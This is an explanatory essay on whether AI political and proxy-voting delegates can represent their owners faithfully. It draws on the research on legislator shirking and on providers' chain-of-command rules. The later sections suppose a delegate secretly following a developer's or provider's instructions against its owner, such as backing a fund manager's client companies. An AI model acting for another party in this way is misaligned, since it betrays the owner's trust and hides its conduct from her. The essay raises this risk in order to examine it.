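# Can an AI Trained on Its Owner's Political Views Represent Them Faithfully?

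## What an AI political delegate is, and what it means to act for someone

An AI political delegate is a program that votes, speaks or bargains for one person based on that person's political views. It is an AI agent, meaning a language model with tools that let it take actions as well as write text. In *One Person, One Bot*, Liat Lavi (2025) proposed giving one to every citizen. Under this proposal, each agent is trained to reflect its owner's opinions, ethical intuitions, social attitudes and preferences about how to distribute resources. When a bill comes up, every agent processes the text and votes as its owner prefers. Owners decide how much freedom their agents have, can change this at any time, and can step in personally on matters they care about.

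Lavi's aim is direct democracy, which large societies cannot run without automation because nobody has time to study every act. Lavi envisions an agent that would be something like a hired lawyer, a skilled surrogate for its owner rather than a digital copy of her. The paper leaves errors, bias and fabricated answers to other researchers and makes the whole model conditional on their success. The model therefore rests on a large assumption, that the agent will act "as its owner prefers". Writers who have examined this assumption disagree. Some expect a trained agent to stray from its owner less than a politician strays from voters. Others expect it to serve somebody else, most obviously its provider, the company that trains or runs the underlying model. Still others doubt that following a person's opinions is the right standard for a representative at all.

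### From digital twins to political proxies

The idea of software that stands in for voters is older than the models that now make it practical. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) lists proposals from 2005 and 2007, under the names "e-democracy" and "deliberationware". The best-known version is augmented democracy. Lavi credits it to Jairo Gudiño-Rosero, but Gudiño-Rosero's own *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) credits César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning. Hidalgo's *Augmented Democracy*, a website of questions and answers, dates the idea to a conversation in Santiago de Chile on 11 January 2018.

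Hidalgo argued that direct democracy fails because people have too little attention to give it. He thought the internet had already solved the problem of communication. When Madrid let residents decide how to spend 30 million euros in one round of public investment, only a few proposals got more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that let the public vote on senate bills got a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo therefore proposed giving each person a "digital twin" that would predict how they would vote on a bill before the national legislature. The twin would use questionnaires, its owner's corrections when it guessed wrong and, with permission, their reading habits, purchases and social media. Owners would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and could switch at any time. Hidalgo wanted the first systems to be unofficial and non-binding, and thought the technology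 of the time was too weak to produce a competent twin.

Language models removed much of that obstacle. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders describe a proxy that works out its owner's position from her voting history and past conversations. It needs to ask her only when her position is unclear, and she can adjust how often it asks. Schneier and Sanders begin with advice on donations, candidates and ballot measures, then imagine a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote. They also say the idea fails if the proxy misunderstands its owner, if someone hacks it, or if it leans towards the views of the corporation that built it.

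### Where people use such agents now

No public election appears to let an AI delegate cast a ballot. Schneier and Sanders introduce the possibility with the words "far more speculatively", and Hidalgo proposed trials with no official force. Swissinfo has reported on a similar scheme, also still a concept, in which the economists Hans Gersbach and César Martinelli would give voters in Swiss and Californian referendums "digital twin citizens".

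The use of AI has advanced faster in company voting. Shareholders vote on directors, executive pay and proposals from other shareholders, and where savers own shares through a fund, the fund's manager usually votes for them. Many managers have relied on two advisory firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion for clients, replaced both with an internal AI platform called Proxy IQ. Fortune (2026) reported that the firm would rely solely on this platform. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, a memorandum from the law firm Wachtell Lipton (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), describes a more limited role, in which Proxy IQ helps to manage the voting, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and produces recommendations for portfolio managers. According to Banking Dive, the firm planned to finish the switch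 in the first quarter of the year.

Proxy IQ differs considerably from Lavi's model. Under J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (April 2026), staff remain responsible for the votes, and for US companies they review only in-house research. The firm still hands some votes to an outside voting service, for example when it has a conflict of interest. Staff vote according to the firm's own view of what raises shareholder value, and by default they don't consider clients' politics. Proxy IQ is therefore better described as an adviser to a human representative.

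Vanguard, another large fund manager, runs a programme that comes closer to individual representation without any AI delegate. Investors choose a ready-made voting policy, which governs their proportionate share of a fund's votes. Vanguard (2026) counted more than half a million participants in September. The programme's weakness is that investors can choose only from the policies on offer. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, give the example of an investor who generally backs climate proposals but makes an exception for the industry she works in. No ready-made policy is likely to fit her, so they propose an AI representative for each investor instead. A US regulator has shown some interest in a related idea. In January 2026 Brian Daly, who directs the investment-management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), asked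 fund advisers to imagine an agent that assesses hundreds of company votes "against your expressed values". Daly was referring to the advisers' own values, wanted people to review the output, and was speaking as director but not for the Commission.

The other setting for AI delegates is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, an online body that runs on a blockchain and whose members typically hold tokens that carry votes. Members decide on funding and rule changes, but proposals arrive faster than most members can read them. The political scientist Andrew Hall reports in Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* that the blockchain project NEAR is building AI delegates for DAOs, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed personal voting agents for them.

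### Three ways to build one

The simplest method is to put a file of preferences in the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. Hall built a delegate this way, working with Anthropic's model Claude to write down his philosophy of corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a suspicion of concentrated power. He then gave the agent a real shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human-rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended a no vote, for reasons Hall recognised as his own. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) uses the same method in research. The prompt contains a policy proposal and a written profile of a voter, and the model answers yes or no with a reason.

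Alternatively, the agent can write the file itself by interviewing its owner and keeping notes. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that works this way. The agent questions its user, selects what to record, and keeps it as a free-text memory that it carries from one discussion to the next. On a schedule set by the user, the agent reviews the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its notes sufficient. It then writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the candidate group statements without the user present. The user can edit the memory, opinion or ranking afterwards. By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and 140 discussions.

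Anthis and colleagues tried a version in which an agent interviewed each participant once, then argued for that person in a group of agents dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. The 746 participants also tried joining the discussion themselves and giving their input to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. They preferred the agents to the single model, and most preferred speaking for themselves to either. The agents closed 68 percent of the gap in reported satisfaction between using the single model and taking part in person.

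Fine-tuning changes a model's internal parameters by continuing its training on examples of what people have said or chosen. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on data from an experiment held during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers saw random pairs of policies from a list of 67, taken from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The models then had to predict choices left out of the training data. All six, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-3 8B, are weak by the standards of late 2026, so the study is more useful as a template than as a measure of what fine-tuning can do now.

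Fulay and colleagues state the difference between prompting and fine-tuning formally. Let $x_i$ be the information about owner $i$ and $p_k$ the proposal up for a vote. The delegate is then a function that gives the probability of a yes:

$$\pi_i(x_i, p_k) = P(y_{ik} = 1 \mid x_i, p_k)$$

With prompting, every owner's delegate uses the same function, and only $x_i$ differs. Using interview notes is also prompting, because they reach the model as text. If the shared model has a slant, every delegate starts out with it. Fine-tuning on one person's record can change the function for that person. Fulay and colleagues expect this to improve accuracy but reduce breadth, since a model tuned only on environmental and social votes might do badly on other issues. Fine-tuning also makes mistakes harder for the owner to correct, because an owner can read and edit a text file but not a set of parameters.

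A fund would combine the delegates' estimates by multiplying each probability by the owner's share of the money, $v_i$, and adding the results to get $\sum_i v_i \pi_i(x_i, p_k)$. Suppose three investors hold 50, 30 and 20 percent of a fund, and their delegates put the chance of a yes at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. The weighted support is 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.59, a majority. If each delegate first rounds its estimate to a yes or no, support is 0.50, a tie. The scheme allows either procedure, so how the fund handles the delegates' uncertainty can decide a vote even when every estimate is sound.

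### Principals, agents and slack

Economists and political scientists describe the problems that arise when one party acts for another in terms of a principal and an agent. The principal wants something done, and the agent does it with some freedom of choice. This use of "agent" has nothing to do with software. The agent's discretion is the range of actions it can take without asking the principal.

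Suppose a woman hires an estate agent to sell her flat. He knows what similar flats have sold for and how keen each buyer is, and she does not, which economists call hidden information. She also cannot watch him work, so she cannot tell whether he rang every interested buyer or stopped after two, which they call hidden action. Now suppose his commission is 2 percent, and an offer arrives £10,000 below the price that another month of viewings would bring. He tells her to accept, because waiting would be worth £9,800 to her but only £200 to him, for a month's extra work.

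The gap between what he did and what she would have wanted is called slack, whatever its cause. Here the cause is shirking, which means that the agent pursued his own aims or saved himself effort. But he might have made the same sale even if he had been happy to work the extra month, because he had once heard her say she was in a hurry and concluded that speed mattered more to her than price. Slack that comes from a wrong picture of what the principal wants is called learning error. She loses the same £9,800 either way, and she can't tell from the sale price alone which of the two happened. The remedies have little in common, though, because a different commission might stop the shirking but would not correct a misunderstanding.

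Professionals who vote on clients' behalf face conflicts of interest like the estate agent's. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's guidelines list situations in which its own interests could conflict with its clients'. In one, a company whose management is asking for votes is also a client, and voting against management could damage the relationship. In another, the shares being voted are JPMorgan Chase's own.

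Like an estate agent, an AI delegate would have information its owner lacks and would act while she is away. It would process bills she has not read. A seller's main wish, a good price, is easy to state, but political views are numerous, partly unformed and sometimes in conflict. The delegate has to reconstruct them from a file, a few interviews or a record of choices. Errors in learning her views therefore deserve at least as much attention as shirking, although shirking has been studied for longer.

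### Four meanings of "faithful"

Slack is the distance between what a delegate does and what its principal would have wanted, but in politics "what the principal would have wanted" can mean several things. An owner might tell her AI delegate in an interview that she supports a higher fuel tax, though she voted against one at the last referendum. When the tax comes up again, it is unclear whether the delegate should follow what she said or how she voted.

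If faithful means matching her stated opinions, the delegate votes yes. Economists use the term "stated preference" for what people say they want. This kind of faithfulness is the easiest to test, because a researcher can ask the owner and the delegate the same new questions and compare their answers. The Brazilian experiment was this kind of test, since the volunteers' choices had no consequences.

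If faithful means matching her actual votes, the delegate votes no. Her votes are evidence of a revealed preference, which may differ from what she says in an interview. Fulay and colleagues would check their representatives by collecting votes on existing shareholder proposals and testing whether the models predict those votes. This is harder in public elections because the ballot is secret, so a delegate will usually have only the owner's account of how she voted.

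Faithfulness can also concern the outcome. Low and colleagues, following Daniel Jarrett and colleagues, require an agent to reach the same collective outcome that its owner would have reached in person. This matters when the delegate does more than vote. Suppose a council is settling the fuel tax and the bus timetable together, and the owner would have given up half of the tax rise for a better bus service. A delegate would miss that outcome if it repeated her opinions accurately but never traded, or if it bargained harder than she would have and won the whole tax rise, even if that pleased her. The way an agent argues affects results. In 5,947 discussions that Anthis and colleagues ran among agents for simulated people, the final budget was closer to a person's own preference when that person had told the agent to write longer messages or to cooperate less.

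Finally, a delegate might be faithful to its owner's interests and vote for whatever would leave her better off, even where she has said and voted otherwise. Fulay and colleagues suggest a mild form of this, in which the representative votes as the investor would have voted with more time and knowledge, which still starts from her values. *From Delegates to Trustees* goes further and compares a model that follows a voter's views with one that looks to the voter's long-term interests. This is a modern form of the old dispute over whether representatives should do what constituents say (the delegate view) or judge what serves them (the trustee view). A delegate's votes can at least be compared with its owner's stated opinions and past votes, but there is no such record of her interests. Somebody has to decide what they are, and if she has handed the matter over, that decision falls to the model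 and the company that trained it.

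## Shirking by elected representatives, and why a trained agent might do less of it

Whether an AI delegate would shirk less than a politician depends partly on how much politicians shirk. Economists and political scientists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly using the voting records of the US Congress. Their work can support optimism about AI delegates in two ways. First, most of the reasons they give for expecting a legislator to shirk don't obviously apply to software. Second, the economist John Lott argued that an agent who shares the principal's aims will serve them even when nobody can punish a lapse, which is roughly what an owner hopes for when she trains an agent on her views.

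### Why a legislator might shirk

*Legislator voting and shirking* (Bender and Lott, 1996) reviews this research. Most of it defines shirking as a failure to act in constituents' interests, which Bender and Lott thought too vague because it doesn't specify which constituents count. They also denied that every vote against constituents' wishes is shirking. Finding out what people want takes work, and sensible constituents would not want their representative to spend unlimited time on it. So some of the gap between a legislator's votes and her constituents' wishes comes from mistakes about those wishes that the constituents themselves would tolerate.

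Shirking in the stricter sense needs a motive, and the literature has concentrated on ideology. A senator who cares about policy may vote as she thinks right even if it lowers her chance of re-election. If so, she should do it more often when the risk is small. Nelson and Silberberg (1987) looked for this pattern in defence votes and found that senators' ideology explained their votes on general spending bills better than their votes on specific projects, where everyone can see who gains and loses. Bender and Lott doubted that this showed shirking, because a liberal senator from Washington state might work hard to win money for Boeing and still want less defence spending overall, and her voters could well agree with her on both.

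A legislator also has reason to shirk because the job takes effort. Reading bills, sitting on committees and turning up to vote take up her time, while most of the benefit goes to other people, much as it does with the estate agent on a 2 percent commission.

Campaign contributions can also lead a legislator to vote against her constituents' wishes. Suppose an interest group offers her money that would buy enough advertising to win 2,000 votes, and supporting the group's bill would lose her 1,500. She gains 500 votes by accepting, so this kind of shirking, unlike the ideological kind, helps her stay in office. The price of a legislator's support depends on who her constituents are. Voting for wheat subsidies loses votes for a congressman from New York City but not for one from rural Kansas. Since a group needs only a majority, it should spend its money on members whose constituents don't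 much care either way.

These temptations should be strongest in a legislator's last term, when voters can no longer remove her. In theory, voters who expect her to shirk in that term should refuse to elect her to it. The term before then becomes her last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier term. The owner of a firm has a reason to behave well until he retires, because he can then sell the firm's good name. A politician lacks this incentive because she can't sell her reputation, though she can endorse a successor.

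### Estimating a senator's own ideology

A senator's votes are public, but there is usually no record of how her constituents would have voted on the same bills. Kau and Rubin (1979), in *Self-Interest, Ideology, and Logrolling in Congressional Voting*, introduced a way around this problem. They used ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group that scores members of Congress on their votes. A member's rating depends partly on her beliefs and partly on her constituents' economic interests, so Kau and Rubin predicted the rating from constituents' economic characteristics and subtracted the prediction from the actual rating. They then used the remainder, called the residual, to help explain votes on particular bills.

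Joseph Kalt and Mark Zupan (1984) applied a two-stage version of this to senators' votes in 1977 and 1978 on regulating strip mining, which extracts coal from the surface. They took their ratings from an environmental group, the League of Conservation Voters. The first stage is a regression that predicts senator $i$'s rating $S_i$ from the average characteristics $C_i$ of the people in her state, such as their income:

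$$S_i = \alpha + \beta C_i + e_i$$

Suppose a state's characteristics predict a rating of 60 out of 100, but its senator scores 72. Her residual, $e_i$, is 12. Kalt and Zupan would say that her constituents wanted a 60 and that the other 12 points reflect her own ideology.

The second stage tests whether those 12 points help to predict her vote on the mining bill. It estimates the probability of a yes from the state's economic stake in the bill, $X_i$, the predicted rating, $\hat{S}_i$, and the residual:

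$$P(\text{yes}_i) = \Lambda(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 X_i + \gamma_2 \hat{S}_i + \gamma_3 e_i)$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If $\gamma_3$ is zero, the residual adds nothing to the prediction. Suppose $\gamma_3$ is 0.05 and everything known about the state implies an even chance of a yes vote. The sum in the brackets is then 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, which gives a probability of about 65 percent. The extra 15 percentage points would count as shirking. In the actual data the residual was a strong predictor, and Kalt and Zupan concluded that senators were promoting "self-defined notions of the public interest".

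Kau and Rubin had been more careful. Their residual also helped predict votes, but they left open whether it reflected a member's ideology, her membership in a voting bloc in Congress, or some economic interest they had failed to measure.

### What else could be in the residual

Sam Peltzman (1984) pursued the last of these possibilities. Suppose the senator's state has unusually many people who fish in rivers downstream of the mines. If the regression includes income but not fishing, it will underestimate how much the state wants regulation. Adding fishing might raise the predicted rating from 60 to 70, and the senator's apparent shirking would fall from 12 points to 2 without any change in how she voted. Peltzman measured constituents' interests more fully than earlier researchers had, using the characteristics of the people who voted for each senator instead of state averages. This reduced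 the estimated effect of ideology but did not eliminate it.

Bender and Lott describe a more basic fault. A regression of this kind makes the residuals average zero, so some must be positive and others negative. Suppose every senator is 10 points more liberal than her voters want. The constant $\alpha$ absorbs the shared 10 points, and many senators still end up with negative residuals, as if they were too conservative. The residual therefore measures how far a senator is from other senators with similar constituents, not how far she is from what her own constituents want.

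Using a rating to explain a vote is also somewhat circular, as Jackson and Kingdon (1992) argued, because a rating is itself a tally of votes. Anything the researcher has left out that influenced those votes has probably influenced the vote on the mining bill too, so the rating and the vote will be correlated whether or not the senator's personal ideology plays any part.

Goff and Grier (1993), in *On the (mis)measurement of legislator ideology and shirking*, questioned whether a state has a single preference that a senator could depart from. Suppose three equally large groups of voters disagree about how to use the revenue from a mining tax. The first group ranks schools first, roads second and tax cuts third. The second ranks roads first, tax cuts second and schools third, and the third ranks tax cuts first, schools second and roads third. Different majorities then prefer schools to roads,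 roads to tax cuts, and tax cuts to schools. Whichever option the senator supports, two thirds of her voters would prefer the same alternative. Goff and Grier noted that when an election involves several issues, generally no position beats all the others.

Each American state has two senators who represent the same population. If that population had a single preference to represent, the two should vote much alike, yet their records often differ greatly. Suppose the senator who scores 72 has a colleague who scores 45. The regression still predicts 60 for both, so their residuals are +12 and −15, and both appear to shirk. But each may be doing what her own supporters elected her to do. Goff and Grier found that senators from the same state differed more where the electorate was more varied, as this explanation would predict. Bender and Lott cite other work which found that the two senators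 had drawn on significantly different coalitions of voters in 81 percent of states.

These objections mean that the residual method cannot establish how much senators shirk, but they do not show that senators are faithful. A senator who ignored everyone could have the same residual as one who perfectly served an unusual group of supporters.

### What changes in the last term

Researchers can test for shirking without estimating what voters want by comparing a legislator's votes before and after she stops facing reelection. If only the threat of losing office makes her vote as her constituents want, her votes should change when that threat disappears. Lott's *Political cheating* (1987) used ratings from six interest groups to compare how the voting of retiring and continuing members changed between the Congress of 1975–76 and the next one. In 199 of 216 regressions, he found no significant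 sign that retirement altered how members voted, and the differences he did find were at most a couple of percentage points. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about 11 significant results in 216 tests, so the 17 he found are weak evidence that retirement changes how members vote. Retiring members did vote about 11 percent less often.

Bender and Lott reviewed all the research up to the mid-1990s and drew four conclusions. In the vast majority of cases, legislators vote in their constituents' interests. Where studies find statistically significant deviations, they are too small to matter, usually a point or two on a voting index. Members who no longer face re-election attend fewer votes. Members who deviate even slightly soon lose their seats. Lott worked on many of the studies behind these conclusions, so the review is not independent, but Poole and Romer (1993)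 also found that legislators voted the same way when they no longer faced re-election.

The last term also helps test whether contributors buy votes. Bronars and Lott (1997), in *Do Campaign Donations Alter How a Politician Votes?*, pointed out that a link between donations and votes proves little, since donors may simply support politicians who already agree with them. Retirement separates the two explanations because donations fall sharply in the last term. Among retiring House members who had been receiving corporate donations, the average fell from $34,700 in the next-to-last term to $5,600 in the last, in 1982 dollars. Labour donations also fell by 84 percent. If the money had been buying votes, the members' voting should have shifted. Bender and Lott, describing the results Bronars and Lott had by 1993, report that it did not, even among members who had received the most.

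Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders (2000) challenged this picture. They compared members' votes in the last six months of successive Congresses and found that departing House members did change how they voted. *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress* (Carson, Crespin and colleagues, 2004) repeated the analysis with an adjustment for each Congress, and the result disappeared. The adjustment matters because everybody's voting shifts more in some Congresses than in others. If many members happen to leave during a Congress with a large shift, their departure will look like the cause of it.

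Rothenberg and Sanders replied that the effect remained after a proper adjustment, in an analysis that treated all departing members as one group. Crespin, Carson and Jenkins split the group again in their rejoinder, *Shirking in the Contemporary Congress Redux*. They found that members running for statewide office had changed their voting significantly, but retiring members had not. The estimate for retirees was 0.017 with a standard error of 0.012, which is too imprecise to rule out a small effect. The estimate is also small compared with the differences between Congresses, one of which was 0.047 on the same scale. House members running for senator or governor still answer to voters, and may have changed their voting to suit the larger statewide electorate.

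Term limits allow a cleaner test because they force members out. Among about 6,200 legislators in states with limits of three terms or more, those in their final permitted term missed about 12.7 percent of recorded votes, compared with a normal rate of about 10 percent. They also sponsored 6 percent fewer bills and did less committee work. These figures come from comparing each legislator with her own earlier terms and with colleagues in the same chamber who could still run. Effort fell more under lifetime limits than where members could return after sitting out a term. Interest groups' average ratings of their votes on abortion, taxes, guns and other issues mostly moved by less than one point out of 100, in no consistent direction. These averages could still conceal individual members who moved in opposite directions.

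Some studies of state legislatures are less reassuring. *Parties, Term Limits, and Representation in the U.S. States* reports shirking among members who were leaving public life, and less among those seeking another office. It attributes this to the end of party pressure, and voters might not mind a representative who stops obeying her party. Aidt and Shvets (2011) found that legislators in seven states brought less state money to their districts once they could not run again. That hurts the district, but in their model elections encourage every member to pursue local spending at the expense of the state as a whole, so a little less of this effort may not be bad.

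### Lame-duck sessions

Until 1933, Congress routinely held lame-duck sessions, which met after an election and included members who had lost their seats or decided to leave. Senator George Norris, who campaigned to end these sessions, feared that a president could buy these members' votes by promising them jobs. In 1922, for example, President Warren Harding asked a lame-duck session to subsidise merchant shipping. Koopman, Mitchell and Washington (2014) recount in *How Lame Are Lame Ducks?* that defeated Republicans overwhelmingly supported the bill and then received a disproportionate share of posts in Harding's administration.

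The example is not typical. *Legislative Shirking in the Pre-Twentieth Amendment Era* (2008), which covers the lame-duck sessions from 1877 to 1933, found little systematic evidence that departing members changed their behaviour. Neither undue presidential influence nor manipulation of the agenda by the majority party was a major problem.

Attendance suffered more. Koopman and colleagues analysed over 50,000 votes in Congress between 1939 and 2013, allowing for the time of year. In ordinary sessions, about 9 percent of House members and 10 percent of senators missed a given vote. In lame-duck sessions, a further 4.67 percent of the House and 3.10 percent of the Senate were absent. Members also voted with their parties less often, by around three percentage points in most comparisons.

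Departing members probably don't account for all of this. According to Koopman and colleagues' figures, about 5 percent of members retire in an average session, and about 6 percent of House members have lost their seats. If everyone else attended as usual, these members, about 11 percent in total, would each have had to miss an extra 42 percent of votes to produce the rise in House absences. Some probably did, but returning members likely stayed away as well, since the next election was two years off.

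Legislators also miss votes for reasons other than laziness. Brown and Goodliffe (2017) found that state legislators, who missed 5 percent of floor votes on average in 2011, tended to avoid close or major votes, apparently to avoid creating a record that an opponent could use. This can't explain why attendance falls in a last term, when a member has no opponent to fear, but it does mean that some ordinary absences are a way of shirking on the votes that matter most.

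### Agents who need no threat

Economists before Lott had mostly assumed that the threat of losing office was what kept politicians faithful, and that a politician's ideology was what led her astray. Lott argued that ideology could prevent shirking. His reasoning can be put in a simple inequality. Let $u$ be the satisfaction a legislator gets from voting as her constituents want, which is negative if she disagrees with them, and let $R$ be what the vote is worth to her in better prospects of re-election. She votes with her constituents when

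$$u + R > 0$$

Suppose two legislators each have an $R$ of 5. The first agrees with her voters about a bill, so her $u$ is 2. The second disagrees, so her $u$ is −2. Both vote as the voters want, because their totals of 7 and 3 are positive, and nobody can tell them apart by their votes. In their last term $R$ falls to zero, and only the first still has a reason to support the bill. If voters manage to elect legislators who agree with them, which Lott called sorting, they do not need a threat to control those legislators. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge later developed a similar idea into a "selection model" of representation.

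The same inequality would explain why retiring members attend fewer votes but don't change how they vote. They still prefer the policies they have always supported, but they also value their free time, and attending no longer improves their chances of re-election.

Sorting depends on voters being able to find out who agrees with them. Lott argued that a legislator who disagrees with her constituents finds it hard to keep voting against her own views, so she deviates from theirs more often and loses her seat. The direct evidence for this is weaker than Bender and Lott suggest. They cite a study of the Senate from 1963 to 1985 in which members who lost their seats had deviated from their constituents by 1.27 percentage points on the ADA index. Few voters could probably have noticed so small a gap, and a senator in a closely divided state might lose for many other reasons. Two later studies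 with similar methods disagreed. One found that deviation reduced senators' support by 5 percent, and the other, by Goff and Grier, found no effect. The finding that politicians seldom change looks solid, as ratings vary three to five times as much between members as over one member's career.

In *Horizon problems in Congress?*, Dabros argues instead that retiring members restrain themselves in their last term because people in their district would resent opportunism and future employers would punish it. If Dabros is right, these members are still responding to a threat, though not the threat of losing an election. An agent with no neighbours and no next job would then have one less reason to behave well.

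Voters may never have had much control over how their representatives vote. If a legislator goes against her constituents on 15 of every 100 votes in every term, a test for change in her last term would find nothing, because it measures how much shirking increases when she no longer faces re-election, not how much there was to begin with. Bender and Lott reply that if members were already shirking as much as they liked, their attendance would not fall in their last term either. But voters and opponents can easily count absences, while judging whether a representative voted correctly on hundreds of bills takes far more knowledge. Elections could well discipline attendance but have little effect on how members vote. Comparing legislators' votes with referendums on the same questions comes closer to measuring the level of shirking, but this is possible on only a few issues.

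### Carrying the argument over to an AI delegate

One reason an AI delegate might shirk less than an elected representative is that it has only one owner. A senator must decide whether to serve the average voter, her own supporters, her party or her donors, and Goff and Grier showed that there may be no correct answer even if she wants to please everyone. An AI delegate does not have to choose whom to serve or combine the views of people who disagree, although its owner may be undecided or inconsistent.

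An AI delegate also lacks most of the motives for shirking. It has no campaign to pay for, so a contributor has little to offer it. Harding's lame ducks were so useful to him because they were looking for jobs, and the delegate isn't looking for one. It doesn't get tired of reading, and it gains no free time by missing a vote. A legislator might skip a close vote to protect her record, but the delegate has no record to defend in an election and can vote every time its owner has asked it to.

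The remaining factor is ideology, where Lott's argument most helps the optimist's case. An AI delegate never faces re-election, so its incentives don't change in a last term. $R$ is zero from the start, and everything depends on $u$. A legislator with no re-election to lose would be faithful only if she happened to share her constituents' aims. The delegate's owner doesn't have to find a candidate who shares her aims, because she can train or instruct an agent to do so. If the process works, the delegate should be as faithful on its thousandth vote as on its first.

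Training also has an advantage over elections in matching an agent to a principal. The 2008 study of lame-duck sessions distinguishes between moral hazard, the difficulty of getting an agent to do what the principal wants, and adverse selection, the difficulty of choosing an agent with similar beliefs. Elections are a crude remedy for adverse selection, because a voter usually picks from a short list of candidates and has to accept the positions she dislikes along with the ones she likes. An AI delegate can follow her views on each issue separately.

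The inequality provides no further safeguard if training gives the delegate the wrong aims. Its owner can correct or replace it, but she cannot count on fear of replacement to make it vote properly in the meantime. The case for optimism therefore depends on detection, and the owner is much better placed to detect shirking than the researchers who studied Congress. They had to guess a state's wishes from its income and occupations, whereas she can answer the same questions as her delegate and compare the answers.

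Suppose the owner goes through 100 past bills and would have voted yes on 60, while her delegate votes yes on 72. The residual is 12 again, but the 60 is now her own answer rather than an estimate. The delegate might have voted yes on 20 bills that she opposed and no on 8 that she supported, which makes 60 + 20 − 8 = 72. The two would then disagree on 28 bills, even though the net difference is 12. A bill-by-bill comparison reveals these offsetting disagreements, which legislators' ratings hide. She would know roughly how much slack there was, which half a century of research has not established for senators. She would have to give her own answers some thought, and the comparison would not tell her whether the 28 errors came from shirking or from learning error.

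### How much there is to gain

If Bender and Lott are right, however, legislators already vote much as their constituents want, and the deviations that researchers can detect come to a point or two on an index. An AI delegate that never shirked on a vote would then be only slightly better. The optimist can't cite sorting as proof that agents with the right aims are faithful and also complain that elected agents routinely betray their voters. That complaint depends on the more pessimistic reading, in which legislators shirk in every term and the tests fail to detect it.

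The gains would have to come mainly from elsewhere, most obviously from attention. Members of Congress miss about a tenth of votes, and their effort falls when nobody can hold them to account. Software could attend every vote and read every bill in full. This advantage is larger in Lavi's direct democracy, where the alternative to an AI delegate is the citizen herself. But legislators in their last term also neglect work such as writing bills and serving on committees, which an agent that only votes on other people's proposals would not do.

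The other gain comes from representing one person instead of a district. If 51 percent of a district supports a bill, a faithful representative votes yes, and she goes against the wishes of the other 49 percent without shirking. Giving each voter a delegate can therefore change the result even when every representative is faithful. Suppose three districts have 100 voters each, and the bill has 51 supporters in the first, 51 in the second and 10 in the third. Three faithful representatives would pass it by two votes to one, but if all 300 voters had faithful AI delegates, it would fail by 188 votes to 112. Whether that result is better depends on how a democracy should count its citizens, which can't be settled by research on shirking.

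The reassuring findings about legislators depend on elections, which fund managers do not face when they vote savers' shares. A saver can move her money, but most savers probably choose a fund for its costs and returns, not for its manager's views on executive pay or climate change. Nothing therefore selects managers for agreement with the savers they vote for, and managers such as JPMorgan's list conflicts of interest that could influence their votes. An AI delegate may therefore have more shirking to remove at a shareholders' meeting than in a legislature.

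## Why a trained agent might still serve someone else

The argument that an AI delegate would shirk less than a legislator assumes that the owner is its only principal and that training can give it her aims. Sceptics doubt both assumptions. The provider shapes the underlying model before any owner uses it and limits what it will do afterwards, and whatever the owner tells the delegate about her politics will leave a great deal out. These objections would still apply if software lacked a legislator's temptations, because neither requires the delegate to be lazy, ambitious or corrupt.

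### The provider as a second principal

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a published document that describes how it wants them to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) announced a new edition, which organises the guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. But the owner's intent is only one of several that count. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints.

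An earlier edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority, and the model should follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. "Root" rules rank highest. They come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and nobody can override them. Below them are system rules, which also come from OpenAI but can vary with the product or the user's age. Developers' instructions come next, followed by users' instructions and then guidelines, which the model can set aside based on context alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with its predecessor and judged this chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

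An owner who sets up her own delegate on an OpenAI model may be outranked only by OpenAI. If another company runs the delegate for her, that company is the developer and outranks her too. Under the scheme Fulay and colleagues propose, each investor in a fund would have an AI representative, and the fund manager might well be the developer. The manager could then tell every representative to support the directors of companies that are also its clients. Unless one of OpenAI's own rules forbade it, that instruction would take priority over the investor's, and she might never see it. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition that users may be unaware of developers' messages and that developers and users may have different goals. It expected developers who restrict their users too much to lose business, but that is weak protection for a saver who chose her fund for its returns.

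OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, as its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains. Campaigning here means producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* repeats the ban on such messages. A delegate that only casts votes would probably not break these rules. One that argues in public for its owner's side of a ballot measure might, especially if a hundred thousand other delegates are doing the same. One that writes to a legislator on its owner's behalf is doing something close to lobbying.

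Limits like these may well protect other people, and an owner's wishes don't always deserve to prevail. But the provider also has its own interests. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI listed three goals for the Spec that it said could conflict: empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and maintaining its own "license to operate" by avoiding legal and reputational harm. Politics is an obvious source of such conflict, since a government might blame the provider when delegates vote down the government's bills.

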